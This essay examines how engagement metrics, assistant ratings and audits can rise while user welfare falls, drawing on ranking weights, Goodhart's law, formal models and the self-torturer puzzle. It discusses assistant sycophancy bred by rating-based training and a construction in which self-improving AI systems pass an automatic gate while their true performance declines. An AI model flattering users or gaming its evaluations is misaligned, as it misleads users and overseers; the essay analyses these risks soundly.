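# When Metrics Improve and Users Are Worse Off: Proxy Measures, Welfare and Consent to Small Changes

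## What proxy metrics, user welfare and stepwise consent mean

Companies that run recommender systems and AI assistants judge them largely by proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the outcome that matters. For a social media feed, these are mostly forms of engagement, such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits. For an assistant, they include users' thumbs-up ratings of its answers. User welfare means how well a person's life goes, so far as the system affects it. It is much harder to observe, and it can fall while a metric rises. Stepwise consent means approval of each change taken separately. Users can approve every change this way and still reject the overall result, so stepwise consent may not protect their welfare.

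An invented case combines the two problems. The operator of a feed releases twenty small updates in a year. Each raises average time spent by half a percent, and none draws complaints. By December the average user spends about 44 minutes a day on the feed, up from 40 in January. The operator then lets a sample of users try the January version beside the current one, and most of them prefer January's. Their preference doesn't prove that the updates made them worse off, since people can be nostalgic, or mistaken about what is good for them. Users' acceptance of each update conflicts with the sample's preference for the January version, and neither is a direct measure of welfare.

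### How a feed orders posts

A ranking system forecasts what a user will do with each post and then applies a rule for how much each forecast action counts. X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because it published much of its ranking code in 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe that version. The system gathers roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user follows, and a simple model cuts the pool down. A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that the user will reply, repost, like and so on. The last step adds these up:

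S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here p_k is the predicted probability of action k and w_k is the weight on that action. The published weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Posts with higher scores go nearer the top.

Some made-up probabilities show how the weights can change a ranking. Suppose post A has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 5% of a like, while post B has 0.5%, 5% and 30%. A scores 0.305 and B about 0.268, so A comes first. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0. If only that weight changes, A falls to 0.135 and B to 0.225, so B comes first. The order reverses although no forecast about the user has changed, so better forecasts cannot fix a bad choice of weights. This is why Li and Gao treat the prediction as forecasting and the weighting as the platform's own judgment.

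Everything in that sum is behaviour. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this biases the system from the start, because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so a model trained on behaviour mostly learns the reactions. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiment of its own. It also simplifies current practice somewhat. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of academics and platform staff. Five of the seven platforms present were already surveying users about individual posts and building models to predict the answers. Most large platforms still rank mainly by predicted engagement.

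### How an A/B test decides a release

An operator that wants to change a weight will usually try it first in an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to the current version or the new one. The two groups then differ only by chance and by the change itself. After a set period, analysts compare the group averages and check whether the gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce. If the target metric has risen and no other metric they watch has dropped too far, everyone gets the new version, which becomes the control in the next test.

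According to Cunningham and colleagues, tests that decide a launch typically run for one to two weeks and look at clicks, impressions (posts shown) and quality scores. Some teams also keep a holdout group, randomly chosen users who don't get the new features, and compare them with everyone else over six to twelve months. The short test works well for checking whether a change moved a particular metric during the test, but it doesn't capture effects that take longer to appear or outcomes that nobody recorded.

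### How ratings train an assistant

An assistant writes its answers instead of picking from existing posts, but its training can have a similar structure. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Some developers also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down of ordinary users. They fit a second model, the reward model, that gives each answer a number r, and they choose its settings so that the numbers reproduce the human choices as well as possible. In the standard form, the modelled probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

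1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developers then train the assistant to write answers with high r, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

Like a reply, the rating is a proxy. People mostly rate an answer when they read it, before they have acted on the advice, and often they cannot check it. If they prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement. The result is called sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

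### Goodhart's law

The general form of the worry comes from monetary policy. In a 1975 article on the United Kingdom, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart (2006) repeated this wording when he applied it to the European Central Bank. According to Radix UK's *Big data*, he has since called it a throwaway line in a speech. The best-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities.

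The law also applies to feeds. Replies may go along with posts that people value, as long as nobody uses replies as a target. Once the ranking rewards replies, authors learn to write posts that attract them, and the ranking itself favours whatever provokes them. Replies increase, but their connection with value weakens. X seems to have met this problem. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a practitioner's unverified reading of the company's public code, Mick reports labels for posts that push people to reply, with a note that predicted replies to such posts do not count in the ranking. He could not confirm that the rule was live.

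The words "tend to" matter in Goodhart's sentence because a metric under pressure can remain partly informative for a long time. Researchers have built formal models of when such a metric diverges from welfare.

### Three accounts of welfare

Any claim that users are worse off depends on a view of what makes a life go well. Philosophers commonly group these views into three kinds, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the first, welfare is felt experience, such as pleasure, contentment and the absence of misery. In the second, it is the satisfaction of a person's preferences, whether or not this feels pleasant. In the third, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and health, are good for people even if they don't enjoy or want them.

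These accounts of welfare can rank versions of the same product differently even when the facts are not in dispute. Suppose a man spends an hour each evening on a video app. One version shows him comic clips, which put him in his best mood of the day. A second teaches him joinery, which he finds frustrating but asked for, and still wants when he thinks it over. A third keeps nudging him to ring old friends and follow local news. He enjoys that one least and did not ask for it, but it improves his friendships and his understanding of what is going on around him. The clips do best on felt experience, the joinery on preference satisfaction, and the nudges probably on a list of objective goods. An experiment that recorded only his mood would assume, without anyone noticing, that welfare is felt experience.

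The second account provides most of the support for engagement metrics. The argument is that adults know their own interests, so if they keep coming back, they must be getting something they want. This argument has merit, and an outsider who overrules people's choices needs a reason. But it depends on which preferences count. Lerman distinguishes between what people do, what they want, and what they value on reflection, and warns that treating these as interchangeable confuses engagement with welfare. A stated preference, what a person says when asked, may differ from all three.

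The system may also change users' preferences. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that repeated selection may reflect an existing taste, the influence of earlier exposure, or both. A toy model in Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, illustrates the influence of earlier exposure. A viewer's attention span halves at each step and then gains the quality of the video just shown, and watch time is the quality of the current video multiplied by attention span. A recommender that learns from watch time is therefore learning partly about the effects of its own earlier choices. A change in what a person wants is called preference shift, and a system that helps to create the wants it satisfies can score well on the second account without improving anything else.

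### Four things that go by the name of consent

The strongest form of consent is explicit agreement, in which someone describes a change and the user understands it and says yes when no would have been easy. The user has then agreed only to what was described. Users who click through terms of service at sign-up agree to a document, but few could tell from it what factors will shape the replies they get months later.

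An accepted default is weaker. X, for instance, made its algorithmic "For You" feed the default timeline for all users, as Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reported in January 2026. A user who leaves the setting alone may like it, or may never have noticed it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document of 2021, which came out in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, on an option to hide the number of likes. When users had to switch hiding on, 0.72% did so. When hiding was already on, 35% left it on. If leaving a default in place revealed what people want, the share who want hidden counts would have to be both under 1% and about a third. (The default was not irresistible either: 65% of the second group switched it off.)

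People who keep using a service are comparing its current version with the alternatives, and the alternative is often to leave and lose touch with people who stay. They can seldom return to the version they first accepted. A person can therefore rationally keep using a feed that has become worse, as long as using it is still better than leaving.

A favourable rating applies to one post or answer. The person who gives it is not approving a change to the system and may not know that the system has changed. Ratings also tend to be high. Participants in the workshop found it hard to get anything but fours and fives on a five-point scale. Users of the invented feed kept using it and accepted the defaults through all twenty updates, but they never explicitly agreed to any update.

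### Better than yesterday, or better than the start

The January version is V₀ and the December version is V₂₀. Each A/B test compared a version with the one before it: V₁ with V₀, V₂ with V₁, and so on. This does little harm for time spent, because gains that last compound into a true gain over V₀. Nobody made the corresponding comparisons for welfare, and the total change in welfare could be bad in two different ways.

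Suppose each update lowers well-being by 0.01 standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes usually move broad measures of this kind by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so experimenters need very large samples to detect an effect. A two-week test would almost certainly not detect a change of 0.01. If the effects simply add, twenty updates lower well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, which is much easier to detect, provided that someone compares V₂₀ with a fixed earlier version.

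Or each user might really prefer every new version to the last and still prefer V₀ to V₂₀. People react less to a change as they get used to it, and this adaptation could produce the pattern by resetting their point of comparison every few weeks. Circular preferences could also produce it. In the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a person takes money for each imperceptible increase in an electric current and ends up in so much pain that he would return all the money to escape it.

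Cumulative change, the difference between the present system and the one first accepted, is not by itself evidence of harm. By Mick's reading, the weight that X puts on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, with intermediate values of −47.52, −52.272 and −53.07. No step was larger than 10%, but together they made the weight 29% more negative. Many users would presumably welcome the change, since it pushes down posts they are likely to dismiss.

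### What a metric audit certifies

A metric audit is an independent check of how a company computes a metric, or of whether it meets a stated standard. Audits are useful because companies get numbers wrong and have reasons to make them look better. An auditor of the invented feed could confirm that time spent had risen by a tenth and that the operator had counted it honestly, but users would still prefer the January version.

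Strathern noticed something similar in British universities, where auditors examined the institution's provision for educating students more than the education itself. In *The Tyranny of Transparency*, Strathern (2000) wrote more bluntly that everyone knows the exercise really tests how amenable academics are to being audited.

Even checking the computation is hard. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced each decision in the finished timeline back to its source in the company's 2025 release, some 615,000 lines of code. At 13 points, the live code depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. One factor marks down posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow. Its default in the code is 0.75, but the running system may override that, so a reader can learn what the factor does but not how strong its effect is. Outsiders also cannot confirm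 that X runs the code it publishes. X published newer code in January 2026 and, in August 2026, a release 10 to 15 times larger that included ranking weights. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that the systems that use the language model Grok to predict rule violations still stayed private.

For assistants, the nearest equivalent is a safety test on a sample of outputs. Li and colleagues object specifically to concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because the sample contained no unacceptable response. That conclusion needs evidence about sustained use. To get comparable evidence about the invented feed, an auditor would need some users still on the January version and a measure of welfare chosen before the year began.

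## Formal models of a metric that rises while welfare falls

Goodhart's law alone implies only that welfare stops rising with a metric, not that it falls. Formal models describe several mechanisms that can make it fall. A system can take resources from goods that the metric leaves out, exploit an impulse that users would rather resist, reduce welfare through an effect that the metric doesn't measure, or cause a harm that the metric gives too little weight.

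### Goods that the metric leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about L attributes of the world but can include only J of them in a metric, where J is smaller than L. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the world can have more of one attribute only by having less of another. An optimiser changes the world in small steps to raise the metric until it is as high as the resource constraint allows.

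Their example is a feed with four attributes: ad revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is the sum A + B + C + D, which is the designer's utility rather than the users' because it includes ad revenue. The constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100 represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only A and B in the metric.

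To illustrate with made-up values, suppose the feed begins in chronological order with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7, and that no attribute can go below zero. The metric is 2 and utility is 16. The optimiser raises A and B together and lets C and D fall together until all four are 5. The metric is now 10 and utility is 20, the highest possible. But the metric can still rise, so the optimiser continues until A and B are about 7.1 and C and D are zero. The metric and utility are then both about 14.1, which leaves utility lower than at the start. An operator who had checked when all four attributes were 5 would have found that the metric and utility had risen together.

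The general results explain this pattern. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because any remaining amount could still be traded for something in the metric. This may be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. The main theorem gives a condition under which it is harmful. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Then, for any u, optimising any incomplete metric eventually pushes utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if one of these sets is not compact, the guarantee fails for some incomplete metric and some course of optimisation.

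Compactness here means roughly that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Given some technical conditions, diminishing returns are enough to produce it, meaning that the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. The assumption fails if, for example, only revenue and diversity matter, utility is A + C, and the constraint is A + C ≤ 10. The optimiser can then swap diversity for revenue indefinitely without loss. So the theorem depends on people not accepting unlimited amounts of one good in place of another, which is plausible for a feed. It also depends on how bad outcomes can get. In the four-attribute example, the loss was small because diversity and well-being could not go below zero.

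The theorem holds for any metric that omits something and any optimiser that maximises the metric fully. It does not specify when the decline begins, though, and a real operator may stop long before then.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose keeping the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the metric is also a gain in utility, but they admit that this is hard when the attributes are many and partly unknown. Alternatively, the designer can review the system at regular intervals and either change the metric or switch the system off. Reviews alone guarantee nothing, because a wasteful optimiser could destroy a lot of diversity between two reviews for a trivial gain in revenue. Reviews help if the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only when doing so improves the metric. The designer should then target the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which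 is the utility gained per unit of resource, and the system must change slowly enough for the reviews to keep up.

In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designer's metric is a good one. When all four attributes reach 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1, and the designer should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining the remedies, by targeting the most and least sensitive attributes while holding the rest fixed, leads to the best possible state. But this requires the designer to know how much each attribute currently matters. Well-being was missing from the metric because nobody could measure it well, and a reviewer would face the same problem.

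### Users who do what they would rather not

A metric can mislead even an operator that cares only about its users' welfare. In the model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, the operator goes wrong by inferring welfare from behaviour, like a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps emptying it. Two processes govern the guest, or the user of a feed. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe a visit:

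- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the span of the content.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item automatically. They call this moreishness.

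A visit has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user gains v − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once system 2 has had enough, the user would like to leave but can do so only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases together gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

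If expected welfare would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the operator makes its content steadily more moreish without changing anything else:

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

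Every increase in p up to 0.9 would look like a success in an A/B test that measured session length. Visits are longest when p is about 0.91, where welfare is exactly zero, and any further increase makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit. Users in the example quit all at once partly because they are identical. If they differed, they would leave at different values of p, and the operator might see a slow loss of users alongside longer visits by those who remained.

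Better data on session length would not solve the problem, because swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of visit lengths unchanged. With v = 4, W = 1, p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, users on average view five items while interested and one while stuck, and gain 14. With p and q swapped, they view two items while interested and four while stuck, and gain 2. Visits average six items in both cases.

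More engagement can also mean more welfare. If p is zero and the operator raises value and span, visits become longer because people get more out of them. The quantities will often move together, since content that grabs people may also be content they value. If v in the table's example rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, welfare increases from 10 to almost 15 when p is about 0.68, then falls to zero when p is about 0.95. Up to the peak, an operator who maximised session length would also be increasing welfare.

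In the model, when the most engaging content is not the best content for users, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can arise without impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos can hold people longer than one good short video because it takes them longer to learn what they came for. If no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare. If p is never above 0.05, values are within 0.1 of 2, and the best possible visit is ten items long, the loss is at most about 2.1 by Kleinberg and colleagues' bound.

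In this model, System 2 forecasts correctly and controls the decision to visit, so users can be worse off than they were with an earlier version of the platform, but not worse off than they would be without it. Someone who keeps underestimating how long they will scroll could be worse off than without the platform, but the model has no such people. It also treats users' tastes as fixed, which excludes preference shift.

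Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, adapts the two-system model to study whether users can protect themselves by ignoring content they regret. System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, system 1 decides for how long, and the algorithm learns the user's type from what they engage with. Suppose a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes and a better one for four. If the user always accepts the better item, they must refuse the tempting one more than 60% of the time before recommending it yields less engagement on average. Each refusal means giving up whatever the tempting item was worth to the user at that moment. Only users who look far enough ahead will do this, and the others end up serving the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, considerably reduces the foresight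 users need. Shirali derives these results mathematically, so they do not show how patient real users are.

### When a good sign accompanies a bad outcome

In the 1980s doctors commonly gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors who had many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice in patients whose irregular beats the drugs did suppress, randomly assigning them to continue with a drug or take a placebo. Patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died more often than patients on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial early, in 1989. The usual explanation is that the drugs could set off fatal heart rhythms.

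Statisticians call a measure such as the irregular-beat count a surrogate. The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves a surrogate that predicts good outcomes. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the paradox more strictly, in terms of average causal effects. The treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate, and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome.

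When users differ, an update can raise a metric and lower average welfare even if increases in the metric would improve welfare on average. Suppose half of a feed's users are quarrelsome and half are sociable. An update leads the quarrelsome users to post four more replies a week and has no effect on the sociable ones. Each extra reply lowers a quarrelsome user's welfare by one point and would raise a sociable user's by three. On average, the update adds two replies per user and a reply adds one point, so an analyst might expect an average gain of two points. In fact, the quarrelsome users lose four points each and the sociable users are unaffected, so the average loss is two points. Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer because the update increases replies only among the users whom replying harms.

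In the example, temperament affects both links, and the operator has no record of it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* attributes the paradox to an unmeasured factor of this kind, combined with a lack of data on the outcome. A randomised A/B test shows how the update affects replies, but temperament still confounds the relation between replies and welfare.

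*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions, based on work by Parast and colleagues, that together are sufficient to rule out the paradox. The first is that people with higher surrogate values have better outcomes, with or without the treatment. The second is that the treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, or at least never downwards. The third is that, among people with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

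The last condition is the hardest to support for a feed. It requires, for instance, that a user who spends 44 minutes on the new version is no worse off than one who spends 44 minutes on the old version. Time spent is the same for both users, so checking this means measuring welfare under the new version or using knowledge from elsewhere. The proxy in CAST probably failed this condition, since a drug that triggers fatal rhythms can harm a patient whose ordinary irregular beats have disappeared.

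Statisticians have made some progress on checking for the paradox. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Yin and colleagues found testable conditions in 2020 that exclude the average version, and Hsiao and colleagues have studied how well conclusions hold up when a new study differs from the one that supplied the outcome data. That second question matters for an operator that validated its metric once and has changed the product since. (The surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures to predict a long-term outcome, needs assumptions of the same sort.)

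Averages can also hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a case in which a treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and improving the surrogate harms nobody, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse for some people. The treatment must then harm them in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate. For example, an update could increase everyone's contact with friends, which is good for all of them, but also show some of them posts that keep them awake.

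### Audits with the wrong weights

Leaving a good out of a metric is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. A weight that is too small can do similar damage, and a change that makes people worse off can then pass an audit as an improvement. Lewis-Sandy (2026), in *The Two Genie Game*, studies this with a story about a village and two genies, which represent AI agents. One genie does whatever leaves the villager feeling that the wish came true. The other audits itself. It forecasts the harm from each possible action on four scales (greed, ego, aggression and deceit), multiplies each forecast by a weight, and chooses the action with the lowest total.

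Let ΔH be the list of harms that the audited agent averts compared with its rival, with one number per scale and a minus sign where it does more harm. Let λ be the audit's weights and δ the average weights that the villagers themselves give to these harms. To form an inner product, one multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The agent always has the option of granting the wish as asked, so its choice can never score worse than that, and this guarantees

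λ · ΔH ≥ 0

But the change in the community's welfare is δ · ΔH, which may be negative. Lewis-Sandy gives a condition that prevents this. If the lists are treated as vectors, welfare cannot fall when the angle between λ and δ and the angle between λ and ΔH add up to no more than 90 degrees.

An invented example with two harms shows how the condition can fail. An operator audits each release of an assistant for misleading answers, with a weight of 1, and for encouraging dependence, with a weight of 0.2. Users care about both equally, so their weights are 1 and 1. Each release averts one unit of misleading answers and adds two units of dependence, so the harm averted is (+1, −2). The two sums are

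audit score: 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = +0.6

user welfare: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1

After ten such releases, the audit score has risen by 6 and welfare has fallen by 10, without any miscounting. The angles are about 34 and 75 degrees, which add up to 109. The audit would have rejected every one of these releases if it had given dependence a weight above 0.5, even one still below the users' own weight.

In Lewis-Sandy's paper, the accumulating steps are stages in one agent's deliberation, but the same arithmetic applies to releases spread over a year. Lewis-Sandy also connects the result with stepwise consent, noting that a user can agree to every step because the only harm they notice is getting smaller. Someone who sees fewer misleading answers each month has a good reason to approve each release, but may not notice a growing dependence.

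Lewis-Sandy's argument about adoption is weaker. He finds that people would adopt an audited agent that harms the community only if it were much more useful to the individual than its rival, by around 0.8 of the most by which the rival can exaggerate its success. But Lewis-Sandy earlier assumes that the audited agent is never more useful to the individual, since it sometimes refuses or modifies requests. The adoption result therefore requires relaxing that assumption, though the weighting problem doesn't depend on it.

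Correcting the weights would require knowing δ. Lewis-Sandy suggests surveys, public deliberation or revealed preference. Revealed preference means inferring what people value from what they do, which brings back the problem Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

### Updates that pass every test

The audit in the example used the wrong weights. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that a test can also fail when it scores every task correctly within its time limit. They consider AI systems that propose changes to themselves, with an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each change. In Proposition 2, they construct a series of changes in which every accepted update raises the score the gate measures and lowers the true score.

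There are n tasks, where n is an even number, 2k. A program's true score is the number of tasks on which it eventually gives the right answer. Its bounded score counts only right answers given within T steps, because the gate has to stop waiting at some point. The gate accepts an update exactly when the bounded score rises. The programs are p₀, p₁ and so on up to p_k. Program p_i answers the first i tasks correctly at once and gets the last i tasks wrong. On each of the tasks in between, it idles for T + 1 steps and then answers correctly. With six tasks, the full series is:

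| Program | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | fast | fast | slow | slow | wrong | wrong | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | fast | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The gate measures the gain but not the loss, because slow answers already count as failures. The bounded score of p_i is i and its true score is n − i. By the last program, p_k, the gate has recorded a gain of k tasks, but the number of tasks the program eventually gets right has halved, from 2k to k.

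The proof doesn't require the program that proposes the updates to deceive the gate, which always measures the bounded score correctly. If the time limit were long enough to include the slow answers, the gate would measure scores of 6, 5, 4 and 3 and reject every update. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend quick tests for each round and an occasional evaluation with a larger budget. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these evaluations.

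Something similar could happen in a two-week A/B test. Suppose a feed replaces articles that people find useful a month later with clips they enjoy at once, and also drops some useful articles altogether. The test would record the new enjoyment but miss the lost usefulness. But in the construction, every fast answer is also a true success, so the true score can never fall below the bounded score and must stop declining when the two meet. A metric such as time spent sets no such floor on welfare, because some of what it counts may be worth nothing to the user.

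### How often this would happen

Most of these results prove that a metric and welfare can move in opposite directions, but they do not establish what share of real product changes have this effect. Moser and colleagues chose their programs to make the true score fall, and they state that they are not claiming any particular system is broken. The omitted-goods theorem is stronger because under its conditions a loss is eventually certain, but it does not predict how many of an operator's next twenty updates will be harmful.

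In the invented audit, the effect on welfare depends heavily on which changes people propose. If the weights stay at 1 and 0.2 and every change stays the same size, but the changes point in random directions, any mixture of more or less of the two harms is equally likely. The audit then accepts half of the changes. About 19% of the accepted changes lower welfare, and the rest raise it. Ten accepted releases would raise welfare by a total of about 17 on average, whereas the changes in the original example led to a loss of 10.

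So wrong weights alone are not enough to make welfare fall over time. The proposed changes also have to tend to bring gains that the metric counts and losses that it doesn't. There are two reasons to expect some tendency of this kind. Attention and screen space are limited, so improving one thing often makes another worse. Staff whose targets depend on a metric will also look for changes that raise it. But teams also fix bugs, speed up loading and remove spam, and these changes may well raise both engagement and welfare.

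None of the models can show how strong the leaning is at a particular company. To estimate that, researchers would have to take a representative sample of the changes the company launched, including unremarkable ones, and measure users' welfare with and without each change. A sample of cases that became known because something went wrong would overstate the leaning.

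## Thought experiments and models of approving one small change at a time

In Moser and colleagues' construction, an automatic gate approves a series of harmful updates because it cannot measure the loss. People can also approve every step of a decline, even when they know everything about each step. This can happen whether their preferences stay the same, they get used to each change, or the changes alter their preferences. A safeguard that works in one of these cases can fail in another.

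### The self-torturer

The self-torturer is the best-known case with fixed preferences. Quinn (1990) introduced it in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, and White (2015) quotes it in full in *The Problem of Self-Torture*. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000, and he cannot feel the difference between any setting and the next. At the start of each week he may try any settings he likes. The dial then returns to where it was, and he either stays there or moves up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he can never move down.

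At every setting he seems to have a good reason to advance, since he will feel no different and will be $10,000 richer. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far enough apart, and at 1000 he is in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to turn the device off. He therefore prefers each setting to the one before it, but he also prefers 0 to 1000, so his preferences form a cycle. For every setting there is another that he likes better, so he cannot decide where to stop by choosing the one he most prefers.

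Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* describes a similar case from ordinary life, in which a smoker would always rather quit after one more cigarette than before it, but would rather quit now than never. Users of the invented feed could have similar preferences.

Quinn's case rules out most of the usual explanations for bad choices. The man knows from his weekly trials how setting 1000 feels, nobody deceives him, and Quinn stipulates that he has the willpower to stop. So clearer notices or a cooling-off period would not help him. Feed users are in a weaker position, because they seldom know what the later updates will be.

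### Where the self-torturer goes wrong

It is fairly clear that he should take a good deal of money and stop before the pain gets bad. White points out that explaining why is much harder, because another step always looks better than stopping.

Quinn argues that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the outset, say 300, and keep to it. When he reaches 300 he will prefer 301, but he knew that when he made the plan. Quinn holds that a reasonable plan still binds him if he correctly anticipated all the facts when he made it, including what he would later prefer. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends the plan differently. He argues that the man should expect to regret abandoning it, because keeping to it is his best protection against going much further.

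White objects that this explains the mistake only for people who made a plan. Suppose the man assumes he will stop in good time, and then ends up at 1000. He has broken no plan, but he has gone wrong in the same way as someone who broke one. White instead judges the man's choices by the plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted it. If that is right, users who never thought in January about how much change they would accept can still complain in December that the feed has gone past any limit they would sensibly have set.

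Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose 2012 paper White discusses, locate the mistake in the whole series of choices. The man's goal of a life reasonably free of pain is vague, like the goal of writing a good book. Writing a book takes many hours of typing, but no particular hour is essential, so someone who skips every session fails to write it even though no single session ruined it. Similarly, the self-torturer acts irrationally by advancing 1,000 times, although no single advance is irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman add that people with vague goals must sometimes be allowed to turn down the option that looks best at the moment, or they could never reach those goals. This is why he may stop at 300. White considers the account incomplete, but it implies that an auditor who examined product updates one at a time might correctly find nothing wrong with any of them, even though the series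 should have ended long before.

Portmore asks whether someone facing a first small change should take into account what they will do next. On one view, possibilism, the man should compare the best outcomes open to him. He could advance to 1 and stop there, which he prefers to staying at 0, so he should advance. On the opposing view, actualism, he should compare what would really happen. If advancing to 1 would lead him all the way to 1000, he should stay at 0. Portmore shows that the two views together produce a contradiction under Quinn's assumptions, and he rejects both. He argues that nobody can be required to do something they could do only by responding inappropriately to their reasons. At some settings, the man could advance only in this way, so advancing is not what he ought to do, even though he prefers it to staying put. This solution depends on an account of which responses are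 inappropriate. Similarly, users who accept an update because they could always refuse the next one are reasoning as possibilists. If they have accepted the last nineteen, they should probably doubt that they could refuse the next.

Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, thinks that people usually misdescribe the problem. Because the man's preferences are cyclic, they do not rank the options, so one cannot say that his rational choices take him from 0 to an option, 1000, that ranks far below it. Andreou focuses instead on how people appraise an option on its own, for example as terrible. Appraisals can differ between distant options even if each option seems to belong with its neighbour when the two are side by side, as with a long row of gradually changing colour patches. An operator could ask users for both comparisons and appraisals. Users who compare V₁₉ with V₂₀ may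 find them equally good, while users who see only V₂₀ may call it bad.

Some philosophers accept that the man should go to the maximum setting, a conclusion most find absurd. Andreou quotes Duncan MacIntosh, who argues that this is right if the man's preferences really are cyclic, because no move makes him worse off than he was just before it. This is consistent, but it treats the comparison with the previous setting as the only one that matters, and the man also cares about the comparison with setting 0.

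Defenders of standard decision theory reject the cycle itself. Andreou cites Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) and Voorhoeve and Binmore (2006) from the critical literature. A common objection to cyclic preferences is that someone who has them can be used as a money pump, paying a little for each swap until he has what he started with, minus the payments. Andreou replies that this cannot happen to the self-torturer, because he can never return to an earlier setting.

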